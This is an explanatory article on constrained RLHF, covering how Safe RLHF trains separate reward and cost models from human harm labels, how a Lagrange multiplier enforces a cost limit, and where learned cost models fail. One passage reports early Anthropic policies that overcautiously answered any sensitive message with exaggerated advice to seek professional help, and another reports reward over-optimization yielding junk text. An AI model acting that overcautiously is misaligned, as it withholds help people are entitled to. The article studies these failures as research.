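# Learned harm limits in language model training: how cost models constrain RLHF and where they fail

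## What it means to put a limit on harm in language model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It helps turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. Most versions of RLHF reduce people's judgments to a single score. Constrained versions use a reward model to score how helpful an answer is and a separate cost model to score how harmful it is. Training then pushes the language model toward the most helpful answers that keep the harm score under a limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for language models, and most later work on harm limits starts from it.

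### RLHF in three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, set the pattern for the field. The researchers started with GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text, and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

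For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst, and the researchers trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model toward answers that scored well. During this stage, the language model is usually called the policy. For any prompt $x$, it is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible responses $y$.

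A ranking shows which answer is ahead but not by how much. To get scores out of comparisons, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests that works equally well for sports teams. It gives each response a score $r$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

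If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$. A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the model scores the winner two points higher than the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two points lower.

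As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the reward model's predictions, so a reward of 3 has meaning only in comparison with other rewards. Ordinary RLHF therefore works with an arbitrary zero. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. But a limit such as "stay below zero" has no meaning until someone defines zero. Dai and colleagues therefore had people label each response as safe or unsafe as well as compare responses, and those labels tie the cost model's zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

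The policy does not chase reward alone. The standard objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which the policy starts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy. To compute it, we divide the policy's probability for a response by the reference model's, take the natural logarithm, and average over the policy's own responses. If the policy is now eight times as likely to write a response as the reference model is, the logarithm is about 2.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty for that response is about 0.21 points of reward.

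The KL penalty discourages drift because the reward model only approximates human judgment and was trained on a limited range of text. A policy that drifts far enough can produce text that scores well but that no person would want. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden changes of language and floods of special characters. This is called over-optimization, and the KL penalty is the usual guard against it. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still have one, though its strength varies a great deal. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set $\beta$ to 0.001 and thought they might not need the penalty at all.

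### One score for two aims

Helpfulness and harmlessness can favor different answers to the same request. Dai and colleagues use the example of a user who asks for help working out how to become a serial killer. Answer A declines and points out that this is illegal. Answer B begins with planning and patience and goes on to give steps. B is more helpful because it does what the user asked, more completely and in better order, but A is less harmful. The slides for their conference talk, *Safe RLHF* (2024), label A "Safe but Helpless" and B "Unsafe but Helpful". In *BeaverTails*, a dataset from the same university, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the similar example of a request for a way to synthesize methamphetamine. Detailed and accurate steps would count as helpful, but also as extremely harmful.

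If people give only one overall ranking, each labeler has to settle this conflict alone, and they may not all settle it the same way. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. With separate questions, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. The gain is modest, and labelers still often disagreed about what they wanted from an answer.

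Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had run into the same conflict and put off resolving it. They had contractors prioritize helpfulness when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because these were "what we really care about".

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately but then trained one model on the mixture. They found that the two aims conflict so strongly that a reward model trained on only one tended to prefer the worse response on the other. A model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance (50%) at picking the less harmful response, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one.

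Training on mixed data fixed most of this, and larger models did better. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on harmlessness in the loss by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in their largest (52 billion). But a reward model that ranks both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs well can still produce an unbalanced policy. Many of their early policies responded to any remotely sensitive message with the same exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. The researchers thought that training had overshot on harmlessness while helpfulness lagged, because refusing is easy to learn. They partly corrected this by manually increasing the share of helpfulness prompts in training.

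Later evidence supports this, though it comes from small models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. Of the test cases that at least one of the two single-objective models got right, the mixed models got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on safety tasks. This is a strict test, because the single-objective models often rank the same pair in opposite ways, and a mixed model can match only one of them. If the trend that Bai and colleagues found holds, larger models would lose less from being trained on both.

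### A limit and its price

The alternative is to keep the scores separate and use constrained optimization, which maximizes one score while keeping another at or below a limit.

Suppose a developer can set how much detail, $x$, a model gives on risky topics. The reward measures helpfulness and equals $12x - x^2$, so more detail helps up to $x = 6$ and only clutters the answer after that. Each unit of detail adds one unit of harm, so the cost is $x$. Without a limit, the best setting is $x = 6$, with a reward of 36 and a cost of 6. If the developer caps the cost at 4, the best permitted setting is $x = 4$, and the reward drops to 32.

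There is another way to reach the same setting, which is to put a price on cost. Call the price $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, and maximize

$$12x - x^2 - \lambda(x - 4)$$

with no limit at all. The best $x$ is now $(12 - \lambda)/2$, and at a price of 4 it lands exactly on the limit. The price has a meaning of its own: it is what the limit costs in lost reward at the margin. If the developer loosens the limit from 4 to 4.1, the reward rises from 32 to 32.39, or about 4 points of reward per point of cost. If the limit were 7, it would never get in the way, and the price would be zero.

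The right penalty weight can be found by adjusting it in steps. With a weight of zero, the best setting is 6, which is 2 over the limit. Raising the weight by half the excess, to 1, lowers the best setting to 5.5. That is still 1.5 over, so the weight rises to 1.75, and it keeps rising in smaller steps until it settles at 4. Safe RLHF adjusts $\lambda$ on the same principle while the policy trains, but it must estimate the average cost from samples.

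A developer who had fixed the weight on cost at 4 from the start would have got the same answer as one who used the limit. The two approaches give different answers when conditions change. The table keeps both the fixed weight and the limit at 4 and varies how much harm each unit of detail does.

| Harm per unit of detail | With a fixed weight of 4 | With a limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | cost 2.5, reward 35 | cost 3, reward 36 (λ = 0) |
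| 1 | cost 4, reward 32 | cost 4, reward 32 (λ = 4) |
| 1.5 | cost 4.5, reward 27 | cost 4, reward 24.9 (λ = 4.4) |

The fixed weight sacrifices helpfulness unnecessarily on mild topics and lets the cost go over 4 on dangerous ones, because it sets how much reward offsets each unit of cost but doesn't cap the total. A limit caps the total and lets the weight vary.

This matters more in language model training than in the toy case, because the policy changes at every step, and so does the cost of its responses. The scales of reward and cost are also arbitrary, so a developer has little idea beforehand how many points of reward a point of cost should be worth. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 for comparison. Using a limit still involves some guesswork, because someone has to choose its value, such as the 4 in the toy case.

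For a language model, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the whole problem in one line, with $c$ for the cost model's score and $d$ for the limit (the original has a different letter):

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d$$

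The $\mathbb{E}$ in front of the cost makes this an expected-cost constraint, which limits the average cost over prompts and responses. Dai and colleagues first wrote down a limit on every response, then replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter condition.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is older than language models. The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a textbook by Eitan Altman that Dai and colleagues cite, adds one or more costs, each with its own threshold. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep each expected total cost within its threshold. Language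 models are an unusually simple case because the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode ends there. The expected total cost is therefore the average cost of a response.

Bai and colleagues came close to the idea of a harm limit in 2022. They wrote that in many cases "harmlessness acts as a constraint on helpfulness", and suggested in a footnote that it might be better to penalize bad behavior more strongly, to improve a model's worst outputs. But they trained on one combined score. About 18 months later, the group at Peking University made harmlessness an explicit constraint, with separate labels, a separate cost model and a multiplier that changes during training.

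This setup is still in use, though some successors replace the limit on the average with a stricter kind of guarantee, and one, SafeDPO, uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning for the same goal. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the problem as the standard constrained RLHF objective, and its experiment on that problem measures harm with a cost model that the Peking University group released publicly.

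### A limit on a learned score

In the toy case the cost was known, but in real training it is the output of a neural network fitted to human labels. The limit applies to that output, the learned cost. The developer cares about true harm, meaning what careful human judges would say of the same response, and the limit controls true harm only as far as the learned cost agrees with it. If the cost model scores a dangerous response as safe, the average stays under the limit, $\lambda$ does not rise, and the training run looks healthy.

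Mistakes of this kind are most likely where examples are few. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data in that range. For cost models, the shortage is in particular kinds of harm. About 55% of the labels in the larger BeaverTails release are "unsafe", but several of its 14 categories each account for less than 6% of the unsafe data, and Ji and colleagues count animal abuse among the less common themes. Category counts can also hide gaps, since a dataset can hold thousands of answers about drugs and weapons but very few that would actually work. Developers set a limit largely because of workable answers like these, and the cost model has the least evidence about them.

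## How a cost model learns from human harm labels

A cost model learns from labels that mark each answer as safe or harmful, which set its zero point, and from rankings of which of two answers to the same question is more harmful. At least one later method dropped the labels but still kept the limit at zero.

### What annotators do

Dai and colleagues took their annotation scheme from the BeaverTails dataset. To build it, Ji and colleagues started with questions that people had written to provoke chatbots into bad answers, many of them from a public Anthropic collection. They kept only the opening question of each conversation, about 14 words on average. Alpaca-7B, a small model that often complies with harmful requests, then wrote several answers to each question, averaging 61 words.

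In the first stage, an annotator reads a question together with one answer and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violations
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- unethical behavior without violence
- sexually explicit content
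- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law or safety
- terrorism and organized crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any harm category. One answer can fall into several categories.

Annotators judge the question and answer together, so a bad question with a good answer can count as safe. If a user makes an antisemitic claim and the assistant simply agrees, the pair is harmful. The annotation guide covers many borderline cases. Factual errors matter only when they touch on safety, law or morality, so an answer that confuses the events of January 6, 2021 in the United States with a Ukrainian election counts as safe. An answer that calls 4,000 mg of salt safe to eat counts as harmful. So does an answer that calls most Trump supporters poorly educated, which gets the same label in the training data as instructions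 for making a bomb.

In the second stage, an annotator sees all the answers to one question, with their labels, and ranks them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, every answer labeled safe must come above every answer labeled harmful. The best answer removes the risk in the question and adds none of its own. A flat refusal is safe, but a refusal that adds useful advice or explains the law ranks higher. For helpfulness, annotators ignore law and morality, so a more detailed and workable crime plan ranks higher. Annotators who think a label is wrong can flag it, and the researchers check it again.

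Because of this rule, the labels already determine how a safe answer ranks against a harmful one, so a ranking adds information only when both answers have the same label. In the first round of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues had 12,811 pairs of two safe answers, 13,687 pairs of two harmful answers and 4,837 mixed pairs, so about 85% of the rankings added information.

Ji and colleagues first tried to collect all the labels in one step. Annotators and researchers disagreed about whether a wrong answer is harmful and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers rejected every batch they received in the first two weeks. Breaking the safety judgment into 14 yes-or-no questions raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, the annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90%.

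### The datasets

BeaverTails comes in two sizes. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor with answers from several Llama-family models.

| Dataset | Questions | Question-answer pairs | Comparisons | Harm categories | Severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-30k | 7,774 | 30,207 | 30,144 | 14 | none |
| BeaverTails-330k | 16,851 | 99,734 | 361,903 | 14 | none |
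| PKU-SafeRLHF | 44,600 | 265,000 | 166,800 | 19 | 3 |

The "330k" in the second name refers to the number of labels. That release has 333,963 labels on just under 100,000 distinct pairs, or about 3.3 annotators per pair, while the smaller release had one annotator per pair. For both BeaverTails releases, the comparison count applies to helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The PKU-SafeRLHF count also includes comparisons in which annotators weighed the two aims against each other and gave a single verdict. In the smaller BeaverTails release, 57% of the pairs are harmful, slightly more than in the larger one.

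The severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF, which run from minor to severe, are useful because BeaverTails doesn't directly record how bad a harmful answer is. BeaverTails' rankings compare only answers to the same question, so they can't show whether the worst answer about shoplifting is worse than the mildest answer about nerve gas.

### How noisy the labels are

The annotators worked for a professional labeling firm. Out of about 200 candidates, the firm kept the 70 who showed good English and matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. The researchers then checked at least 10% of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the labels they checked. This process keeps the annotators close to the researchers' standard, but the annotators agree with one another much less.

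We can turn agreement into a rough error rate. Suppose each question has a right answer and each annotator finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

| What annotators judged | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one annotator |
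|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF: one overall preference | 61.65% | 74% |
| Safe RLHF: safety | 66.53% | 79% |
| Safe RLHF: helpfulness | 69.00% | 81% |
| BeaverTails-330k: harmlessness ranking | 60.91% | 73% |
| BeaverTails-330k: helpfulness ranking | 62.39% | 75% |
| BeaverTails-330k: safe or harmful | 81.68% | 90% |

Dai and colleagues compare their 66.53% figure with the one for overall preferences, so it presumably refers to rankings. Under this simple model, about one in five safety rankings is wrong, compared with one in ten safe-or-harmful labels. The labels that set the zero point are therefore more accurate than the rankings that order the answers around it.

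The BeaverTails figures also weaken the case that separate questions produce more agreement. The two ranking figures average 61.65%, the same as Dai and colleagues report for a single overall preference. That may be a coincidence, and the two papers used different sets of answers. Dai and colleagues also found that the share of annotators' work that passed the researchers' inspection fell from at least 90% to below 80% when annotators gave only an overall preference, which supports separating the questions.

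Errors are probably less evenly spread than the simple model assumes. At the other extreme, annotators could agree on every clear pair and guess at random on the rest. Agreement of 66.53% would then mean that about a third of the pairs are clear and two thirds are toss-ups. The difference affects whether more annotators are worth paying for. If every annotator is right 79% of the time on each pair, a majority vote of three is right 88% of the time, but extra votes can't settle a toss-up. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because the cost models in Safe RLHF predict about three quarters of the rankings they have not seen, and no model could predict more than 67% if two thirds of the rankings were random.

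Mistakes that everyone makes don't show up in agreement rates. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. The annotators also followed the same guide and passed the same test. Passing that test would not ensure that an annotator could tell a working recipe for a nerve agent from a useless one. If all three annotators who read a working recipe mistake it for nonsense, the dataset records perfect agreement.

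### The loss, term by term

The cost model starts as a copy of a language model. Dai and colleagues used LLaMA-7B and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number, the cost $C(x,y)$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

Each training example pairs a more harmful response, $y_w$, with a less harmful response, $y_l$, to the same prompt. The subscripts stand for "win" and "lose", so the winner in this loss is the more harmful response. Each response also has a label $s$, which is $+1$ for harmful and $-1$ for safe.

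The ranking term is the Bradley-Terry loss from ordinary reward modeling, with harm in place of quality:

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)$$

When annotators disagree, this term limits the gap between the two costs. If 79% of annotators call one answer worse, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.3 and rises as the gap widens further.

To bring in the labels, Dai and colleagues imagine a response $y_0$ that sits exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful, and give it a cost of zero. A harmful label then works like one more comparison, in which an annotator has said that $y$ is worse than $y_0$. The Bradley-Terry model gives this the probability

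$$P(y \text{ is worse than } y_0) = \sigma\big(C(x,y) - 0\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

For a safe label the comparison goes the other way, and its probability is $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. Multiplying the cost by $s$ covers both cases. Nobody has to write the imagined response, because only its score enters the formula. With one classification term for each of the two responses, the full loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = &-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\big] \\ &-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)\big] \\ &+ \mu\, \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)^2\big]\end{aligned}$$

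The last term, a regularizer, penalizes large scores of either sign. Dai and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0 in the first round of training and to 0.01 in the next two.

A user asks whether drinking and driving is illegal. One answer, adapted from the annotation guide, says that it is illegal but that the user should drive slowly. Annotators label this answer harmful. The other answer, which is safe, says that it is illegal and that the user should call a taxi. Suppose the cost model gives the first answer a cost of 1.5 and the second a cost of −0.5. The next table shows the loss for this pair with $\mu = 0.01$, and how the loss changes when both costs move up or down by 3.

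| Costs (harmful, safe) | Ranking | Harmful label | Safe label | Regularizer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, −0.5 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 4.5, 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 2.58 | 0.13 | 2.85 |
| −1.5, −3.5 | 0.13 | 1.70 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.93 |

The ranking term is the same in every row because the gap is always 2. Almost all of the increase comes from whichever answer is now on the wrong side of zero.

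When both answers are harmful, the ranking term pushes the milder answer's cost down, while the label term pushes it up. Without the regularizer, these effects balance when the milder answer's cost is halfway between zero and the worse answer's cost. If the worse answer has a cost of 4, the milder one settles at 2. The loss can therefore separate two harmful answers while keeping both costs above zero, in the harmful range. The same pattern holds below zero for two safe answers.

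The regularizer stops scores from growing indefinitely. Without it, a more extreme score would always reduce the loss on a label that no annotator disputes, if only slightly. With $\mu$ at 0.01 and no ranking term, a harmful answer's cost would stop rising at about 3.4.

### What fixes the zero point

Suppose a cost model has learned only from rankings. Now add to every cost some amount $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the amount cancels:

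$$\big[C(x,y_w) + b(x)\big] - \big[C(x,y_l) + b(x)\big] = C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)$$

Each prompt can have its own $b(x)$, of any size, without changing the ranking loss. In the table below, two cost models score two answers to a question about bicycle repair and two to a question about burglary.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair: worse answer, better answer | 0.5, −0.5 | −3, −4 |
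| Burglary: worse answer, better answer | 0.5, −0.5 | 6, 5 |
| Average cost if the policy always gives the better answer | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Every gap is 1, so the two models fit the rankings equally well. But a policy that always gives the better answer meets a limit of zero under model A and exceeds it under model B. More ranking data cannot show which model is right.

A real network can't fit $b(x)$ freely for each prompt, because it uses the same weights for all of them. It may well learn to assign refusals a low cost whatever the question, so its scores can still carry some information about harm across prompts. But the ranking data doesn't mark a boundary between safe and harmful responses, so where the scores cross zero depends on the network's starting weights and the details of training.

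The labels supply that boundary. A harmful label on an answer about burglary pushes the answer's cost above zero, regardless of the other answers to that question. Dai and colleagues added the classification terms because they had found that ordinary preference models struggle to capture a threshold. The zero point still depends on the 14 categories and on the annotation guide's rulings about salt and Trump supporters.

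### Limits of zero without harm labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical safety test to Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF leaves out the classification terms and trains its cost model on rankings alone. The paper describes these terms as a way to "artificially inflate" the costs of harmful responses and push down those of harmless ones. That description omits that the terms also set where zero falls on the cost scale.

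HC-RLHF nevertheless uses zero as the threshold for harm. In their plots, Chittepu and colleagues count every response with a cost above zero as harmful. In one experiment, they ran the method 30 times with a limit of zero on the average cost, and it never returned a model that exceeded the limit. This shows that the method can keep an average of learned scores below a chosen number. It is weak evidence that the models were safe, because the rankings used to train the cost model don't establish which scores correspond to harm. They trained their Safe RLHF baseline with the same cost model, so the baseline also lacked the labels that Dai and colleagues had used. They also had a GPT-4 model compare pairs of responses directly, and those comparisons don't depend on that threshold.

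The regularizer could make this worse. Chittepu and colleagues took most of their settings from Safe RLHF, which used the regularizer in its later rounds. If they kept it, it would push $b(x)$, which the rankings leave open, toward the value that makes the average cost of each prompt's training answers zero. A cost of zero would then mean "about as harmful as the usual answer to this question", so roughly half the answers about bicycle repair would count as harmful and roughly half the answers about burglary would count as safe.

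It is harder to tell how Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained the cost model in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, because they give two descriptions that can't both be exactly right. Their method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of the policy's costs with that of the reference model. They write that they trained the cost model with the standard Bradley-Terry objective, and the equation they cite has only the ranking term. In the next sentence, they write that they used the same cost-modeling procedure as Safe RLHF, which includes the labels. They also built on the Safe RLHF code.

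They found that the reference model's average cost was close to zero, which either the regularizer or the labels could explain. A regularizer with no labels would tend to produce that result. The labels could also produce it if about half of the reference model's answers were harmful, and the cost model scored 45% of them as harmful.

Where the cost model's zero lies matters less for RAD's constraint than for HC-RLHF's, because RAD compares two sets of costs from the same cost model. Adding a constant to every cost doesn't affect that comparison, but adding an amount that varies from prompt to prompt generally does, because it changes which responses count among the worst 10%. The shares of safe responses that Chittepu and colleagues report, such as 93% for Safe RLHF and 97% for one version of RAD, depend directly on where zero lies.

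### Why a safety classifier is not enough

Dai and colleagues tested a simpler design that kept the labels, which fix the zero point, but dropped the rankings. They trained a classifier to separate safe answers from harmful ones and used its raw score, before conversion into a probability, as the cost. In GPT-4's evaluation, the resulting policy improved much less in harmlessness than the one trained with their cost model.

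Ji and colleagues ran a fuller version of the test. They trained 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, and used either the highest or the average of the 14 probabilities as the cost. They then used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model.

| Training signal for harm | Win rate on helpfulness | Win rate on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model trained on rankings and labels | 85.57% | 82.57% |
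| Highest of 14 classifier probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Average of 14 classifier probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| One combined ranking, no separate cost | 65.07% | 68.64% |

Both classifier versions did worse on harmlessness than a model trained on one combined ranking of helpfulness and harm. The version that averaged category scores did worst. Ji and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the number of categories an answer falls into is a poor guide to how harmful it is. An answer that clearly belongs to only one category gets an average of 1/14, or 0.07, even if that category is child abuse, while a rude answer that touches on four categories gets 0.29.

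The cost model's advantage probably comes from its graded scores, because reinforcement learning depends on score differences between a policy's answers. If one answer about making a weapon is vague and another gives working instructions, a classifier might rate them 0.98 and 0.99 likely to be harmful, so training would barely favor the vague one. A cost model trained on rankings might score them 2 and 4. The raw score that Dai and colleagues used doesn't flatten out near 1, but it still reflects the classifier's confidence that an answer is harmful. An obvious insult can be easier to recognize as harmful than subtle instructions for poisoning someone.

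But some of the gap in the table may come from changes in the experiment other than the grading. A probability can't fall below zero, so a limit on it can't sit in the middle of the scale as it does for a cost model. Ji and colleagues also replaced one overall safety judgment with 14 separate ones.

Dai and colleagues point out that if a developer instead keeps the rankings and drops the labels, there is no way to tell whether the policy is over the limit. The method then has no basis for adjusting $\lambda$ and reverts to RLHF with a fixed weight on cost.

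Even with both kinds of data, the cost model learns degrees of harm only among answers to the same prompt. The labels put every harmful answer above zero, and the rankings order the answers to one prompt, but neither determines how an insult should score relative to instructions for making nerve gas given in response to a different prompt. Both could end up with a cost of 3. Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so it would then treat the two as equally bad, and a very safe answer to another prompt could offset either one.

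## How the policy is trained under a cost limit

The limit on every response that Dai and colleagues first wrote down allows no answer to any prompt to have a cost above zero:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

Taken literally, no ordinary language model can meet this condition, because it gives every possible sequence of words some probability, however small. The condition would also need a separate Lagrange multiplier for every pair of prompt and response. The expected-cost constraint that they used instead needs only one multiplier, $\lambda$. It requires that

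$$J \le 0, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] - d$$

where $J$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit $d$. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$ to the policy's current cost.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes two responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words somewhat more likely and so gives the policy more varied responses to learn from. The reward model and the cost model then score each finished response.

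The algorithm needs a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy writes. It assigns the whole reward and cost to the last token and zero to the earlier ones. The KL penalty applies at every token, because the algorithm can compare the policy's probability for that token with the reference model's.

Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty equally between the two scores. If $k$ is the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to write the response, the adjusted reward and cost are

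$$\hat r = r - \tfrac{\beta}{2}k, \qquad \hat c = c + \tfrac{\beta}{2}k$$

The training signal combines them and divides by $1+\lambda$:

$$\frac{\hat r - \lambda \hat c}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}k$$

Suppose a response has a reward of 4, a cost of 2 and a $k$ of 2.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the signal is 0.9 when $\lambda$ is 1 and −0.6 when $\lambda$ is 3. Raising $\lambda$ therefore makes training discourage a response it would have encouraged, even though the response's reward and cost haven't changed.

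Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps updates from growing with $\lambda$. Reward has a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ in the signal and cost has the rest, so the two are weighted equally at $\lambda = 1$, and reward has 91% of the weight at $\lambda = 0.1$. Splitting the KL penalty between reward and cost keeps its weight fixed at $\beta/2$. Relative to reward, however, the KL penalty has a weight of $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$, which rises with $\lambda$. A policy over its cost limit therefore faces a heavier penalty on cost and a stronger pull toward the reference model.

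The policy is updated with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in early RLHF. PPO estimates each token's advantage, which is how much better or worse the token turned out than expected. It raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. To prevent large jumps, it gives no further credit for moving a token's probability more than a set percentage from its value when the policy wrote the response. Dai and colleagues set this limit at 10%, so a token with a positive advantage and a starting probability of 0.20 earns no further credit above 0.22.

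They also added a second loss that keeps the policy imitating the examples used to fine-tune the starting model. The weight on this loss fell from 8 in the first round of training to 2 and then 1.

The limit $d$ doesn't appear in the policy update. Adding 3 to every cost would also add 3 to the expected cost, so the advantages would stay the same. The limit and the cost model's zero point affect training only by changing $\lambda$.

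### How the multiplier moves

After each policy update, the algorithm estimates $J$ from a moving average of recent costs and changes $\lambda$ by the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \cdot \lambda \cdot J$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed. Working with the logarithm guarantees that $\lambda$ stays above zero. The extra factor of $\lambda$ on the right comes from calculus, since it appears when we differentiate the penalty $\lambda J$ with respect to $\ln \lambda$. It makes the multiplier's speed depend heavily on its current size. The table shows the change in one step with $\alpha$ at 0.04.

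| Current λ | Average cost 5 over the limit | Average cost 5 under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2% | −2% |
| 0.5 | +11% | −10% |
| 1 | +22% | −18% |
| 2 | +49% | −33% |
| 5 | +172% | −63% |

If the average cost stayed 5 over the limit, $\lambda$ would need about 46 steps to climb from 0.1 to 1, but only six more to pass 20. In practice the policy adjusts and the cost falls, so the climb from 1 to 20 should be rare. The slow start is the more realistic problem. A policy that has spent a long time inside its limit will have a small $\lambda$, so if its answers then become more harmful, reward will still dominate the signal for many updates. The moving average adds more delay.

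A simpler rule adds $\alpha J$ to $\lambda$ and sets any negative result to zero. With the same numbers, it would raise $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 in one step.

Dai and colleagues changed these settings from round to round.

| Round | Cost limit | Starting λ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

A limit of −3 requires the average cost of responses to be well below zero, on the safe side. Each round used a newly trained cost model, so a cost of −3 may not mean quite the same thing in the second round as in the third.

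### The Beaver experiments

Dai and colleagues started with a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They chose it partly because it gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, giving the cost model both kinds to learn from. They ran the process three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they collected answers from the latest model, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. The policy from one round became the reference model for the next. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model to find new prompts it handled badly.

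The evaluation prompts covered the 14 harm categories. They included held-out questions from public datasets and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

People and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs. Dai and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. The table gives Beaver-v3's lead over Alpaca-7B and its expected share of wins.

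| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | +364 (89%) | +238 (80%) |
| GPT-4 | +245 (80%) | +268 (82%) |

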